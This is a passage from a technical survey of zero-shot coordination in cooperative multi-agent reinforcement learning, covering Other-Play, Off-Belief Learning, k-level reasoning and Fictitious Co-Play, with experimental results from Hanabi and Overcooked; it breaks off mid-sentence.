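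A symmetry also turns one policy into another. If the original policy takes action $a$ after history $\tau$, the relabelled policy $\phi(\pi)$ takes $\phi(a)$ after $\phi(\tau)$. A team earns the same return if both members adopt the same relabelling, so self-play has no reason to prefer one version to another. Other-Play instead relabels only one of the two players, and maximises the average return over the set $\Phi$ of all symmetries:

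$$J_{\text{OP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\big]$$

Forkel and colleagues give a small game that shows the effect. Two players act at the same time and both receive the reward in the table:

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Play 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Play 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Swapping actions 1 and 2 for both players leaves the table unchanged. A team that always plays action 1 earns 2 in self-play. Under Other-Play, the partner's action 1 becomes action 2 half the time, so the same team averages 0. A team that always plays action 3 still earns 1, so Other-Play selects it.

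Hu and colleagues proved that a policy's Other-Play score equals its return when each player independently picks a random relabelling before the game starts. Applying the same symmetry $\phi_1$ to both players never changes the return, so $J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))$ equals $J(\phi_1(\pi_1), \phi_1\phi(\pi_2))$. If $\phi$ is equally likely to be any symmetry, so is the combination $\phi_1\phi$, whatever $\phi_1$ is. The two players' relabellings are therefore independent:

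$$J_{\text{OP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2 \sim \Phi}\big[J(\phi_1(\pi_1), \phi_2(\pi_2))\big]$$

In the small game, a team that always plays action 1 thus scores the same as two players who each toss a coin to choose between actions 1 and 2.

Hu and colleagues use this result to argue that the best possible meta-equilibrium is for both designers to use Other-Play. They define a meta-equilibrium as a choice of learning rule for each designer such that neither can gain by changing rules alone. Without shared labels, any learning rule must return all relabelled versions of a policy equally often, and Other-Play finds the policy whose versions do best when mixed in this way. The argument assumes that the designers know the game's symmetries and have no labels to break them with. It also tacitly assumes that the best solution is unique.

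### Permuting colours in Hanabi

Hanabi's symmetries are the 120 ways of rearranging its five colours. The ranks are not interchangeable, because players must build each stack in order. In Other-Play, the training program draws a random rearrangement of the colours for each player at the start of every practice game and keeps it until the game ends.

Suppose Alice's rearrangement swaps red and blue, and Bob's leaves the colours alone. Alice's network receives red cards as blue, and when it outputs a blue hint, the game gives Bob a red one. A convention in which blue means "discard your first card" would fail here, so training discourages it. The rest of training is unchanged, so designers can add these rearrangements to any self-play algorithm.

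Hu and colleagues added it to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), with and without an auxiliary task in which the network also predicts whether cards are playable or safe to discard. They trained 12 agents with each method:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
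| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-Play greatly improved cross-play scores and barely lowered self-play scores. But the auxiliary task alone improved cross-play more than Other-Play alone did. Hu and colleagues think the task encourages agents to rely on grounded information. Cross-play also depended on the network design. Other-Play agents with the simplest networks coordinated almost perfectly with one another, while those with larger networks developed different strategies.

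Some arbitrary conventions also survive the rearrangements. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card. Rearranging the colours does not disrupt this convention, because it treats them all alike.

The 20 board game club members who played with the self-play bot also played one game with a bot trained with Other-Play and the auxiliary task. They played with the two bots in random order and knew nothing about how either worked. Two people played each deal, one with each bot. The Other-Play bot averaged 15.75 points and the self-play bot 9.15. The Other-Play bot scored higher on 15 of the 20 deals, tied on two and scored lower on three. Players lost all three lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play bot, compared with 85% of games with the self-play bot.

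An earlier hand-written bot, designed to play with people, had averaged about 15 in a separate test. Other-Play reached a similar level without human data or hand-written conventions. But the Other-Play test was small, and the two bots it compared were trained in different set-ups, so Other-Play may not explain the whole difference between them.

### Best solutions that clash

Even with Other-Play, the SAD agents scored over eight points lower with one another than with their training partners. Imperfect training may explain part of this gap. Differences in code are a less likely cause, because Wolski and colleagues found that they added almost no loss in Yokai. Treutlein and colleagues suggest a more basic problem: a game can have several best Other-Play solutions that do not work together.

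They first made the assumption about labels precise. In their label-free coordination game, each designer receives a copy of the same game with randomly chosen labels and trains a joint policy on it. The designers then translate their policies back to the original labels, and one member from each team plays together. The label-free coordination problem is to find the learning rule that yields the highest reward when every designer uses it.

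Other-Play can fail in this problem even with only two levers and two rounds. The players earn 1 in each round if they pick the same lever and −1 otherwise, and they see each other's first choice before the second round. Nothing distinguishes the levers at first, so the players choose at random and match half the time. If they don't match, they choose at random again. If they match, they can guarantee a second match by both repeating their choice or by both switching levers. Other-Play does not rule out either plan, because each player keeps one relabelling for the whole game and the players learn from the first round how their labels line up.

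A team of repeaters or a team of switchers earns 0.5 on average. A repeater paired with a switcher earns −0.5, because whenever they match in the first round, they miss in the second. Of the 320 teams that Treutlein and colleagues trained with Other-Play, 51% followed one plan and 49% followed the other. The average cross-play score was −0.03.

#### Breaking the tie

Their remedy is for each designer to train several teams with Other-Play, rank them with a shared tie-breaking formula and keep the top one. The formula must give the same value to relabelled versions of a team and must never leave a tie between incompatible teams. Treutlein and colleagues first replaced the labels in each game record with numbers in order of appearance, so that "left, left" and "right, right" get the same numbers but "left, right" gets different ones. They then used a neural network with fixed random weights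 to turn each record into a single number, and averaged the results over many games to get the team's value.

With eight or more teams to choose from, this raised the cross-play score to 0.50, the highest possible. Treutlein and colleagues also proved that Other-Play with a suitable tie-breaking formula is optimal in the label-free problem, and that no designer can gain by being the only one to abandon it.

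They still consider the remedy unsatisfactory, because the designers must agree on an arbitrary formula. Only four of 20 randomly generated formulas favoured repeating a choice that worked, although that seems the more natural plan. A shared preference for simple plans could justify repeating, but the label-free problem does not require the tie-breaking formula to have any such justification.

In some games, choosing between the best Other-Play solutions is not enough for agents from separate runs to coordinate. Treutlein and colleagues' second example adds a third lever and a third round, in which player 1 has a task of its own that earns 1. Because this task distinguishes the players, Other-Play can train one particular player to change levers after a mismatch, although neither is the obvious one to move. Compatible teams earn 2 on average, but agents from separate runs earned 0.90.

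Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both players to choose at random again after a mismatch. If the players also repeat their choices after a match, they earn 1.5. Other-Play never learns this plan because a team that assigns the move to one player earns more in training. Tie-breaking can't select the plan either, because it only chooses among teams that Other-Play has produced. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the formal problem does not fully capture the aim of zero-shot coordination.

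An older theory by the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten has the opposite fault. With ten levers and two rounds, a natural translation of the game into their framework lets the labels change independently between rounds, so players who matched in the first round would still choose at random in the second. Other-Play lets them return to the lever that worked. Returning does not tie with switching here, because the players have no way to agree on which of the other nine levers to switch to.

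### Building the symmetries into the network

Other-Play trains the network to treat relabelled situations as equivalent, but the network may learn this imperfectly. In *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022) guarantee that the network treats them as equivalent. A policy is equivariant if relabelling everything an agent has seen relabels its action in the same way. For example, if an equivariant Hanabi agent would name red in some situation, it would name blue if red and blue were swapped throughout.

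Their method can make any existing network $\psi$ equivariant by averaging over a set $G$ of relabellings:

$$S(\psi)(\tau) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} g^{-1}\,\psi(g\,\tau)$$

For each relabelling $g$ in $G$, the program relabels the history, runs the network and translates the output back to the original labels. It then averages the results. $G$ has to be a group, meaning that combining two of its relabellings or undoing one always gives another member of $G$. Relabelling the history beforehand then only reorders the terms being averaged and relabels the output to match.

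Averaging over all 120 colour rearrangements would be expensive, so Muglich and colleagues used groups of five and ten. The group of ten changed the cross-play scores of already trained agents as follows:

| Agents | Original | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2.52 | 3.61 |
| Independent Q-learning | 10.53 | 13.62 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 15.32 | 16.48 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 23.77 | 23.89 |

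Averaging does not change a network that is already equivariant. The Other-Play agents improved with averaging, so training with all 120 rearrangements had not made them fully equivariant.

The improvement for plain SAD agents was small. If a network responds very differently to each rearrangement, averaging its responses can produce nearly random play, which is equivariant but useless. Averaging also does not remove conventions that treat all colours alike, and designers still have to supply the symmetries.

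### Learning symmetries from play

Supplying the symmetries can be difficult. Finding all the symmetries of a Dec-POMDP is as hard as the graph isomorphism problem, which is to decide whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. A designer may also overlook some symmetries, as with the board rotations in Yokai.

In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) look for a broader kind of relabelling that agents can learn by playing. An expected return symmetry turns every optimal self-play policy into another optimal policy, but does not have to preserve the rules of the game. Suppose two players earn 1 immediately if both choose the first action, and 1 a step later if both choose the second. Swapping the actions changes when the reward arrives, so it is not a symmetry of the game, but it is an expected return symmetry because it turns each optimal convention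 into the other. Every ordinary symmetry is also an expected return symmetry, since it preserves the return of all policies.

The formal definition uses policies that favour better actions but give every action some probability. Otherwise, a relabelling could behave arbitrarily in situations that optimal teams never reach.

For Hanabi, each designer learned these symmetries separately:

1. The designer trained six teams by self-play and then kept their policies fixed.
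2. For each of 64 randomly chosen swaps of two actions, the designer trained a network to relabel the observations so that the relabelled teams still scored well. Training also encouraged relabellings that can be undone and combined.
3. The designer kept the 11 relabellings that best preserved the score and used them in place of the game's symmetries in Other-Play.
4. The designer trained five policies in this way and entered the one with the highest score.

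Muglich and colleagues compared five agents from each of three methods, all based on independent PPO:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| Other-Play with all 120 colour rearrangements | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| Other-Play with 11 learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 |

The learned symmetries raised cross-play scores by 13 points over the true colour symmetries, even though no one told the agents which parts of Hanabi were interchangeable. This supports the view that many clashing conventions involve more than colour. The Other-Play score is lower here than in the 2020 experiment, but that experiment used a different base algorithm.

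The results in OvercookedV2 were much less convincing. In the simple kitchen with a button that reveals the recipe, the learned symmetries raised average cross-play from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play fell from 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores narrowed mostly because agents did worse with their own partners.

The method also depends on which self-play teams the designer starts with, and it does not solve the two-lever game. No relabelling of levers and observations turns repeaters into switchers, so the two plans remain separate solutions. The problem disappears with three levers. Players who match repeat their choice, because they cannot agree on which of the other two levers to switch to, and players who chose different levers both move to the unused one.

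### High entropy instead of known symmetries

Forkel and colleagues nearly closed the cross-play gap in Hanabi with a larger entropy bonus, a method that needs no list of symmetries. For teams of two to four, raising the bonus's weight $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.05 was enough. Their best two-player cross-play score was 24.46, slightly above the best earlier method's 24.30.

The small three-action game shows why this works. Against a partner who chooses at random, actions 1 and 2 each earn one third on average, while action 3 earns 1. With a small bonus, a chance preference for action 1 can reinforce itself until both players always choose it. A large bonus keeps the partner's choices spread out, so action 3 still earns the most on average. In this game, separate runs became fully compatible once $\alpha$ passed a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2.

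Forkel and colleagues proved that every Dec-POMDP has such a threshold if the policy is a table with separate entries for each history. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks. Above the threshold, training that follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps reaches the same joint policy from any starting point. That policy must be equivariant, because if relabelling it by a symmetry changed it, training would have a second endpoint. They originally claimed the same for training with larger, noisy steps, but found a mistake in that part of the proof and now offer it as a conjecture.

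The bonus has to apply to each decision separately. If agents also receive credit for the entropy of later decisions, a larger bonus can encourage arbitrary conventions. Suppose earning 2 in the three-action game leads to an extra round with ten actions that all give no reward. Agents can get a larger entropy bonus by reaching that round, which gives them another reason to settle on action 1 or action 2.

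Even when training can end in only one policy, that policy may be bad. In the two-lever game, choosing at random in both rounds is always a possible endpoint, so above the threshold it is the only one. The players then earn 0 on average, less than the 0.5 that two repeaters earn. High entropy also fails in Yokai and in the Cat and Dog game with the larger penalty. In some kitchens of the original Overcooked, however, cross-play kept improving up to an $\alpha$ of 0.50. Earlier studies had used at most 0.1.

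Agents that were compatible across training runs were also not necessarily compatible with partners that play like people. Chirra and colleagues paired the high-entropy Hanabi agents with bots trained on human games, and the pairs averaged 11.64 points. Agents trained with the small bonus averaged 13.60 with the same bots, a difference that could be due to chance. The high-entropy agents averaged only 4.41 with the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows conventions.

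## Off-Belief Learning and how past actions are interpreted

Other-Play and a large entropy bonus discourage arbitrary conventions, but agents trained with them still learn from practice what a partner's actions imply. Off-Belief Learning (OBL), which Hu, Lerer and colleagues introduced in 2021, lets the designer control these inferences. The designer picks a starting policy $\pi_0$, such as acting at random. The agent then learns a new policy $\pi_1$ as if everyone had followed $\pi_0$ up to now and will follow $\pi_1$ from now on.

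The assumption about the past is deliberately false, since the agents actually play $\pi_1$ from the first move. In ordinary self-play, a signal's meaning and the partner's reason for sending it depend on each other, and separate runs end up with different conventions. With OBL, a signal's meaning depends only on $\pi_0$, which stays fixed during training.

### The counterfactual value

Let $\tau^i$ be agent $i$'s own history and $\tau$ a possible course of the whole game, including the hidden cards. The value of the agent's position is

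$$V^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(\tau^i) = \sum_{\tau} B_{\pi_0}(\tau \mid \tau^i)\; V^{\pi_1}(\tau).$$

$B_{\pi_0}$ is the belief the agent should hold if everyone had followed $\pi_0$, and $V^{\pi_1}(\tau)$ is the expected remaining reward if everyone follows $\pi_1$ from $\tau$ onwards. Hu and colleagues call this value counterfactual because $\pi_0$ did not really produce the history. An action's value follows in the same way, with $\tau'$ for the course of the game one step later:

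$$Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(\tau^i, a) = \sum_{\tau} B_{\pi_0}(\tau \mid \tau^i)\Big[R(s, a) + \sum_{\tau'} P(\tau' \mid \tau, a)\,V^{\pi_1}(\tau')\Big]$$

The OBL operator turns these values into probabilities with a softmax:

$$\pi_1(a \mid \tau^i) = \frac{\exp\big(Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(\tau^i, a)/\kappa\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(\tau^i, a')/\kappa\big)}$$

The temperature $\kappa$ controls how strongly the policy favours better actions. An action worth $\kappa$ more than another is about 2.7 times as likely, so at a very low temperature the agent almost always takes the best one. Actions of equal value get equal probability, so the agent doesn't break ties arbitrarily. Every action has nonzero probability, so $\pi_1$ implies a definite belief after any action, which matters when a designer applies the operator again with $\pi_1$ as the starting policy.

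### The Cat and Dog game step by step

In this game, Alice sees the pet and can signal with a light, pay 5 to remove the barrier, or end the game for 1. Bob can guess the pet for 10 or −10, or end the game for 0.5. Suppose $\pi_0$ chooses at random, and the temperature is close to zero. The calculation starts with Bob's move, the last in the game:

1. If Alice used the light or left it off, Bob treats her choice as random. A random Alice does the same for cats and dogs, so he still gives each pet a probability of one half. Guessing is worth 0 on average, and he ends the game for 0.5.
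2. If Alice removed the barrier, Bob sees the pet and earns 10 by naming it. What he sees does not depend on her policy.
3. Alice expects Bob to act as in steps 1 and 2. Either setting of the light is worth 0.5 to her, ending the game is worth 1, and removing the barrier is worth $-5 + 10 = 5$. She removes the barrier.

Even at a temperature of 1, Alice removes the barrier about 97% of the time. The random team loses about 0.9 points on average, and the new policy earns close to 5.

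OBL never finds a code worth 10, however many times the designer applies the operator. The softmax still makes Alice use the light occasionally, but she does so equally often for cats and dogs, so Bob can infer nothing from it.

### What Hu and colleagues proved

For any starting policy and any temperature above zero, exactly one $\pi_1$ satisfies these equations. The proof works backwards from the last move. This is possible for a team here because the beliefs come from $\pi_0$ rather than from the policy still being calculated. These beliefs and the rewards determine the values at the last step, and the softmax turns those values into a single set of probabilities. Those probabilities determine the values one step earlier, and so on back to the start.

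Designers who agree on the starting policy $\pi_0$, the temperature and the number of times they apply OBL should therefore get the same policy in separate runs if they compute it exactly. A uniformly random $\pi_0$ treats equivalent labels alike, so the unique policy that results must too. OBL then avoids choosing arbitrarily between symmetric options, and unlike Other-Play, it doesn't need a list of the symmetries.

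Hu and colleagues also proved that $\pi_1$ is at least as good as $\pi_0$, apart from an error that vanishes as the temperature approaches zero. This may seem surprising, since the agents act on false beliefs. The argument replaces $\pi_0$ with $\pi_1$ one move at a time, starting from the last. At each replacement, all the earlier moves still come from $\pi_0$, so the beliefs are correct, and all the later moves already come from $\pi_1$. Compared with $\pi_0$, the softmax can lose at most $\kappa \ln|A|$ at that move, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. Over at most $T$ moves, this gives

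$$J(\pi_1) \;\ge\; J(\pi_0) - T\,\kappa\,\ln|A|.$$

In a Hanabi game with 70 moves and 20 actions, a temperature of 0.001 limits the loss to about 0.2 points. If repeated applications eventually stop changing the policy, the beliefs are no longer false, and the result is approximately an equilibrium. It may not be the best equilibrium, since in the Cat and Dog game the process stops at a policy that scores 5.

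A third theorem shows that if the starting policy ignores private information, OBL yields an optimal grounded policy as the temperature approaches zero. This is the best policy for agents that draw no inferences from one another's choices. The result holds because the factor for the partner's policy in Bayes' theorem is the same for every hand the agent might hold, so it cancels, leaving only what the rules reveal.

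Random play in Hanabi doesn't quite meet this condition. A hint must point to at least one card, so the number of legal hints depends on the hand, and a partner who picks a legal hint at random reveals slightly more than the hint's literal content. When Fukushima and colleagues simulated such partners, plays failed only 0.10 to 0.53 percentage points less often than the literal content predicted.

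### Training with simulated transitions

Exact beliefs and values are out of reach in full Hanabi, so Hu and colleagues trained networks to estimate both. A belief network first learns from games played with $\pi_0$ to predict a player's own hand, one card at a time. A second network then learns the action values. Cui, Hu and colleagues, in *Off-Team Learning*, describe what happens at each turn of a practice game:

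1. The belief network samples a hand that the acting player might hold if $\pi_0$ had produced the history so far.
2. The program puts this hand into a copy of the game.
3. In the copy, the player acts and the partner responds, both using the policy being learned.
4. The program records the rewards and the estimated value of the player's next turn, then throws the copy away. The real game continues with the real hand.

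The network's estimate for the player's action moves towards the target

$$G' = r'_t + \gamma\, r'_{t+1} + \gamma^2 \max_a Q(\tau'^{\,i}_{t+2}, a),$$

where the primes mark quantities from the copied game.

The copy keeps the network from learning conventions. If the partner happens to name colours only when a card is playable, playing the hinted card in the real game would nearly always succeed, and the network would learn to rely on the habit. In the copy, the card's identity comes from beliefs that assume past actions were random, so the card is playable only as often as the rules and the visible cards imply. The theorems don't guarantee that separate runs will match, because the networks are approximate and the agents play their highest-rated action instead of sampling from a softmax.

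### Cognitive hierarchies and k-level reasoning

Behavioural economists use cognitive hierarchies to model how people reason about one another in games. K-level reasoning is a variant in which each level responds only to the level directly below it, not to a mixture of all the lower levels. Level 0 usually plays at random. Like the first level of OBL, level 1 interprets past actions as random, but it also expects its partner to play randomly in the future.

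This is why a level-1 Alice ends the Cat and Dog game at once. A level-1 Bob would guess correctly after seeing the pet, so a level-2 Alice who was sure she was playing with a level-1 Bob would remove the barrier. If she thought Bob was equally likely to be level-1 or random, her expected return from removing it would be only about 0.1, so she would still end the game.

Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, note that everyone who starts from the same level 0 should in principle arrive at the same hierarchy. But a best response is undefined in situations the partner never creates. A level-2 Bob who trains only with a level-1 Alice never gets a turn, because she always ends the game. He might guess "cat" whenever the light is on because of how his network was initialized. A level-3 Alice can then exploit this accident, which brings an arbitrary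 code into the hierarchy. OBL avoids the problem because it defines Bob's response to every action, however rare.

The assumption about future play makes a large difference in Hanabi. Level 1 of a k-level hierarchy scores about 4 points when paired with itself, because it trained with a partner that wastes the team's lives and ignores hints. The first level of OBL interprets past actions the same way but assumes competent play from then on, and scores 20.92.

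#### Training all levels at once

Designers normally finish training each level of a hierarchy before starting the next. When Cui and colleagues trained agents this way, each level learned habits that suited one fixed partner. Their level-5 agents scored 22.77 with the level-4 agents they had trained with, but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. The share of games in which the team lost all its lives rose from 0.4% to 19.8%.

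Synchronous training runs all the levels in parallel and regularly sends each one an updated copy of its partner. With this method, the two scores were 23.47 and 23.16, and teams from different runs lost all their lives in only 0.6% of games. Training all five levels took 24 hours in total, while sequential training took 24 hours per level.

Cui and colleagues suggest that training with a partner that is still learning helps. Policies are nearly random early in training and become more definite over time. An agent whose partner is changing therefore sees a wider range of situations and can infer less from any one action. A belief network was less accurate at predicting hidden hands from the play of ten successive versions of a level-1 agent than from that of the final version alone. The next-level agent therefore has to rely more on grounded information.

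They also trained an extra agent to respond to the whole hierarchy, with most weight on the top two levels. The comparison below includes three bots that none of the agents trained with. Color Bot signals playable cards mainly by naming their colour, and Rank Bot by naming their rank. Clone Bot imitates how people played in 208,974 games on the website Board Game Arena.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Color Bot | With Rank Bot | With Clone Bot |
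|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 | – | 8.55 |
| OBL, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 14.46 | 16.00 |
| K-level, sequential | 16.97 | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| K-level, synchronous | 22.29 | 22.14 | 17.21 | 15.90 | 15.86 |
| K-level, synchronous, with extra agent | 23.40 | 23.29 | 17.62 | 17.01 | 16.59 |

OBL has the best cross-play score and is far ahead with Color Bot. The extra agent does better with Rank Bot and slightly better with Clone Bot, even though its training, unlike OBL's, never sets up a game with a chosen hidden hand. A synchronous cognitive hierarchy was weaker than k-level training, scoring 21.42 in cross-play and 14.59 with Clone Bot. Most of its training partners came from the lower levels, which made hints less reliable.

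### How conventions return at higher levels

A grounded policy leaves useful information unused. To recover some of it, designers apply OBL again, so that level 2 interprets past actions as if level 1 had taken them. The self-play score rises from 20.92 at level 1 to 24.10 at level 4. The higher levels use conventions, but each can interpret only habits that the level below already had.

Fukushima and colleagues measured this as the gap between the actual failure rate of plays and the rate predicted from the literal content of the hints. The gap grew from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. Higher-level agents played cards that looked riskier, with a predicted failure rate of 24.1% instead of 7.8%, but their plays failed less often.

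Most of the change comes from one rule, which is to play a card as soon as the partner names its colour. Fukushima and Puphal found that level 5 makes 40% of its plays this way. Going by the hint's content alone, 41.1% of these cards should be unplayable, but only 0.8% are. When the researchers stopped level 5 from playing these cards at once, it played many of them a turn later, and the average score fell by 2.03 points. When they stopped it from playing any card if it had been told only the colour, the score fell by 5.77 points.

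The rule probably developed from grounded play. A level-1 agent gives hints that help its partner find playable cards, so its colour hints point to playable cards more often than chance, and the next level can learn this pattern. The rule would also explain why OBL does so much better with Color Bot than with Rank Bot.

Level 1 makes mistakes because it treats a competent partner as a random one. When it plays its newest card without any hint about it, the play fails 13.9 points more often than the literal prediction. A competent partner would probably have pointed out a playable card, so the lack of a hint is evidence that the card isn't playable, but level 1 doesn't account for this. At level 5, such plays fail 23.5 points less often than predicted.

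### Off-team learning

OBL's belief network is trained on games played by one level but used in games played by the next. This mismatch is worst at the start, when the training games come from random players. Those players lose their lives quickly and score almost nothing, while the level-1 agent that uses the network's beliefs reaches about 20 points and therefore plays long games unlike any in the training data.

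Training the network on level 1's games with the true hands as answers would teach it the wrong beliefs, because level 1's actions depend on its observations and the network is supposed to treat them as random. Off-team belief learning constructs the right answers one move at a time. It samples a hand from the network's current belief, lets the random policy make the next move in a copy of the game, and trains the network on the result. Meanwhile, the real game continues with level 1's policy to reach the later positions that the network needs to learn.

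The off-team study tested this in a version of Hanabi with two lives, where the levels differ more. At level 3, the cross-play score rose from 23.05 to 23.76. The researchers then removed a check that rejects impossible hands. The ordinary belief network produced a possible hand at only about 83% of moves in level-1 training, compared with more than 99.5% for the off-team version. The level-1 cross-play score was 16.71 with ordinary beliefs and 21.15 with off-team beliefs.

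The same idea can let an agent train with a wider range of partners. OBL interprets their past actions as if $\pi_0$ had chosen them, so the agent doesn't learn their conventions. In standard Hanabi, ordinary OBL reached its best cross-play score, 24.10, at level 3 and fell to 23.99 by level 5. Agents that also trained with partners from neighbouring levels scored 24.24, and 24.30 when their belief networks also trained on the wider range of games.

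This helps less with partners who use other conventions. After training on 3,200 games played by the partner bot, average scores rose from 14.47 to 15.66 with Rank Bot and from 16.19 to 16.64 with Clone Bot. These gains are small compared with the variation between runs. The OBL agents now caused at least a quarter fewer of the games that ended by losing the third life, but they had caused only 23% of such losses with Rank Bot and 11% with Clone Bot. The partner bot caused the rest, presumably often by misreading an OBL agent's hint, and training the OBL agent more broadly does not change how its partner reads hints.

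### Partners with human conventions

OBL has been one of the better methods for playing with bots trained on human games. In the November 2026 tests by Chirra and colleagues, OBL level 4 averaged 19.70 with the AH2AC2 bots, about eight points more than the high-entropy agents did. It averaged only 5.19 with the Will-Hanabi bot, which strictly follows a written set of human conventions. That bot scores 21.05 with a copy of itself, so its own weak play does not explain the low score. The tests scored a game as zero if the players lost their third life. If the other games averaged 20 points, about three-quarters of all games must have ended that way.

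The AH2AC2 bots also learned from people who use those conventions, but further training through self-play may have made them more tolerant of unusual hints. Good cross-play between runs does not predict either result. A newer six-level version of OBL, built on independent PPO, scored 24.32 with agents from other runs but only 14.92 with the AH2AC2 bots and 5.56 with the Will-Hanabi bot. It differs from the older version in both algorithm and number of levels, so the cause of the drop with the AH2AC2 bots is unclear.

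OBL also takes a lot of resources to train, since each level needs its own policy and belief network. Designers have to agree on how many levels to train, because agents trained to different levels interpret the same hint differently. Training also requires a simulator that can start from any hidden hand and play on from there. Such a simulator is easy to build for a card game, but much harder to build for a setting whose rules the designer does not fully know.

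More levels may not be enough to produce some human conventions. In a finesse, a hint about one card tells a player to play another. Fukushima and Puphal looked at 193 cases in which people played a card that no hint had touched, immediately after a colour hint about a different card. Based on the hints' literal content, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. Plays that follow a colour hint about another card make up 2.64% of human plays and 0.28% of level 5's. If level-1 players never use such a hint to point to another card, a level-2 player has no reason to read it that way and gains nothing by giving it. The same obstacle recurs at every level, much as repeated applications of OBL never find a code in the Cat and Dog game.

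## Training for varied partners and identifying a partner during play

Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning work best when the partner's designer has used the same method. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) posed the broader problem of ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent must join competent teammates it has never met. In their example, passers-by rush to help an injured cyclist in a foreign country. The passers-by share a goal but not a language, and must work out who will call an ambulance and who knows first aid.

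Unlike the partners in zero-shot coordination, these teammates may not know they are on a team. But the newcomer may have several games to learn how they play.

Stone and colleagues propose comparing two newcomers by taking a team that performs a task well, removing a random member and putting each newcomer in the empty place in turn. After many tasks and teams, the newcomer with the higher total score is the better ad hoc player for that pool of teammates.

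The newcomer's designer cannot reprogram a weak teammate, but the newcomer can sometimes teach it. Stone and Kraus studied this with slot machines. Suppose arm 1 always pays 10, but only the newcomer can pull it. Arm 2 pays 10 four times in five and otherwise nothing, and arm 3 always pays 2. The teammate pulls whichever of arms 2 and 3 has the better average so far. If arm 2 has been pulled only once and paid nothing, the teammate will keep pulling arm 3. The newcomer can pull arm 2 instead of arm 1, giving up 2 points on average. Four times in five, this raises arm 2's average to 5 and the teammate switches to it, earning 6 more points per turn on average. The expected gain exceeds the 2 points given up even if the teammate has only one turn left.

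Stone and colleagues imagined a complete ad hoc player as having a set of strategies and a method for recognising which kind of teammate it has met. Much of the later work instead trains a single policy with many partners and relies on the network's memory to recognise the kind of partner.

### Fictitious Co-Play

The best-known method of this kind is Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. It works as follows:

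1. The designer trains 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random seed.
2. The designer keeps three versions of each agent: the untrained network, the version that first reached half of the final reward, and the finished one. This gives 96 partners.
3. The designer freezes these partners and trains a new agent with them, drawing a partner at random for each game.

The new agent maximises its average return over the population $\mathcal{P}$:

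$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\rho \sim \mathcal{P}}\big[J(\pi, \rho)\big]$$

Partners trained from different seeds follow different conventions, and their earlier versions play badly. Because the partners never change, the new agent has to do all the adapting. In ordinary population training, by contrast, the agents learn by playing with one another and tend to end up playing the same way.

Strouse and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked and measured how much each source of variety helped. These are the average numbers of soups delivered per game over five kitchens:

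| Test partner | All three versions | Finished versions only | Finished versions with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The earlier versions took no extra work to produce, and adding them to the population more than doubled the score with the human imitator. With them included, varying the network design as well gave no further benefit.

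In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of agents. Fictitious Co-Play delivered more soups with them than agents trained by self-play, by population training or with a human imitator, and people preferred it to all three. In kitchens with two pots, it also behaved more like a person, using its favourite pot about 56% of the time, compared with 57% for humans, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. The comparison with the agent trained with a human imitator is limited because the researchers had recorded only five human games per kitchen and divided them between two imitators. More recordings might have produced a better training partner.

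A population of self-play agents also leaves out some kinds of partner. In Overcooked, for example, self-play is unlikely to produce a cook who never fetches onions, because such a cook would score nothing with a copy of itself. *PopGen* (2026) tested Overcooked agents with cooks who do only part of the work. With a cook who loads and starts the pot but never serves, Fictitious Co-Play served 3.0 soups per game, and the paper's own agent, PopPlay, served 8.1. With a cook who plates and serves soup but never fetches onions, PopPlay put about five onions in the pot, while a self-play agent put in none. Fictitious Co-Play also did little when its partner had already taken over the plating.

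### Seeking different partners on purpose

Designers can also reward the training partners for being different. One measure of variety compares how the partners would act in the same situation. With $H$ for entropy and $\bar\pi$ for the average of the $N$ partners' action probabilities, it is:

$$D = H(\bar\pi) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} H(\pi_j)$$

Suppose one partner always turns left at a junction and another always turns right. Their average is an even split, which has an entropy of one bit. Each partner's own choice has zero entropy, so $D$ is one bit. Two partners who both toss a coin have the same average, but $D$ is zero because they behave alike.

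TrajeDi (trajectory diversity) applies a measure of this kind to whole courses of play. Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP) instead rewards the entropy of the average policy, $H(\bar\pi)$. That reward is equally high for both pairs at the junction, so it can produce random partners as well as partners with distinct habits.

Two partners can also behave differently in ways that don't matter, such as by taking different routes to the same pot. Several methods therefore look for partners that are incompatible. If $\rho'$ is a partner already in the population, a new partner $\rho$ learns to maximise

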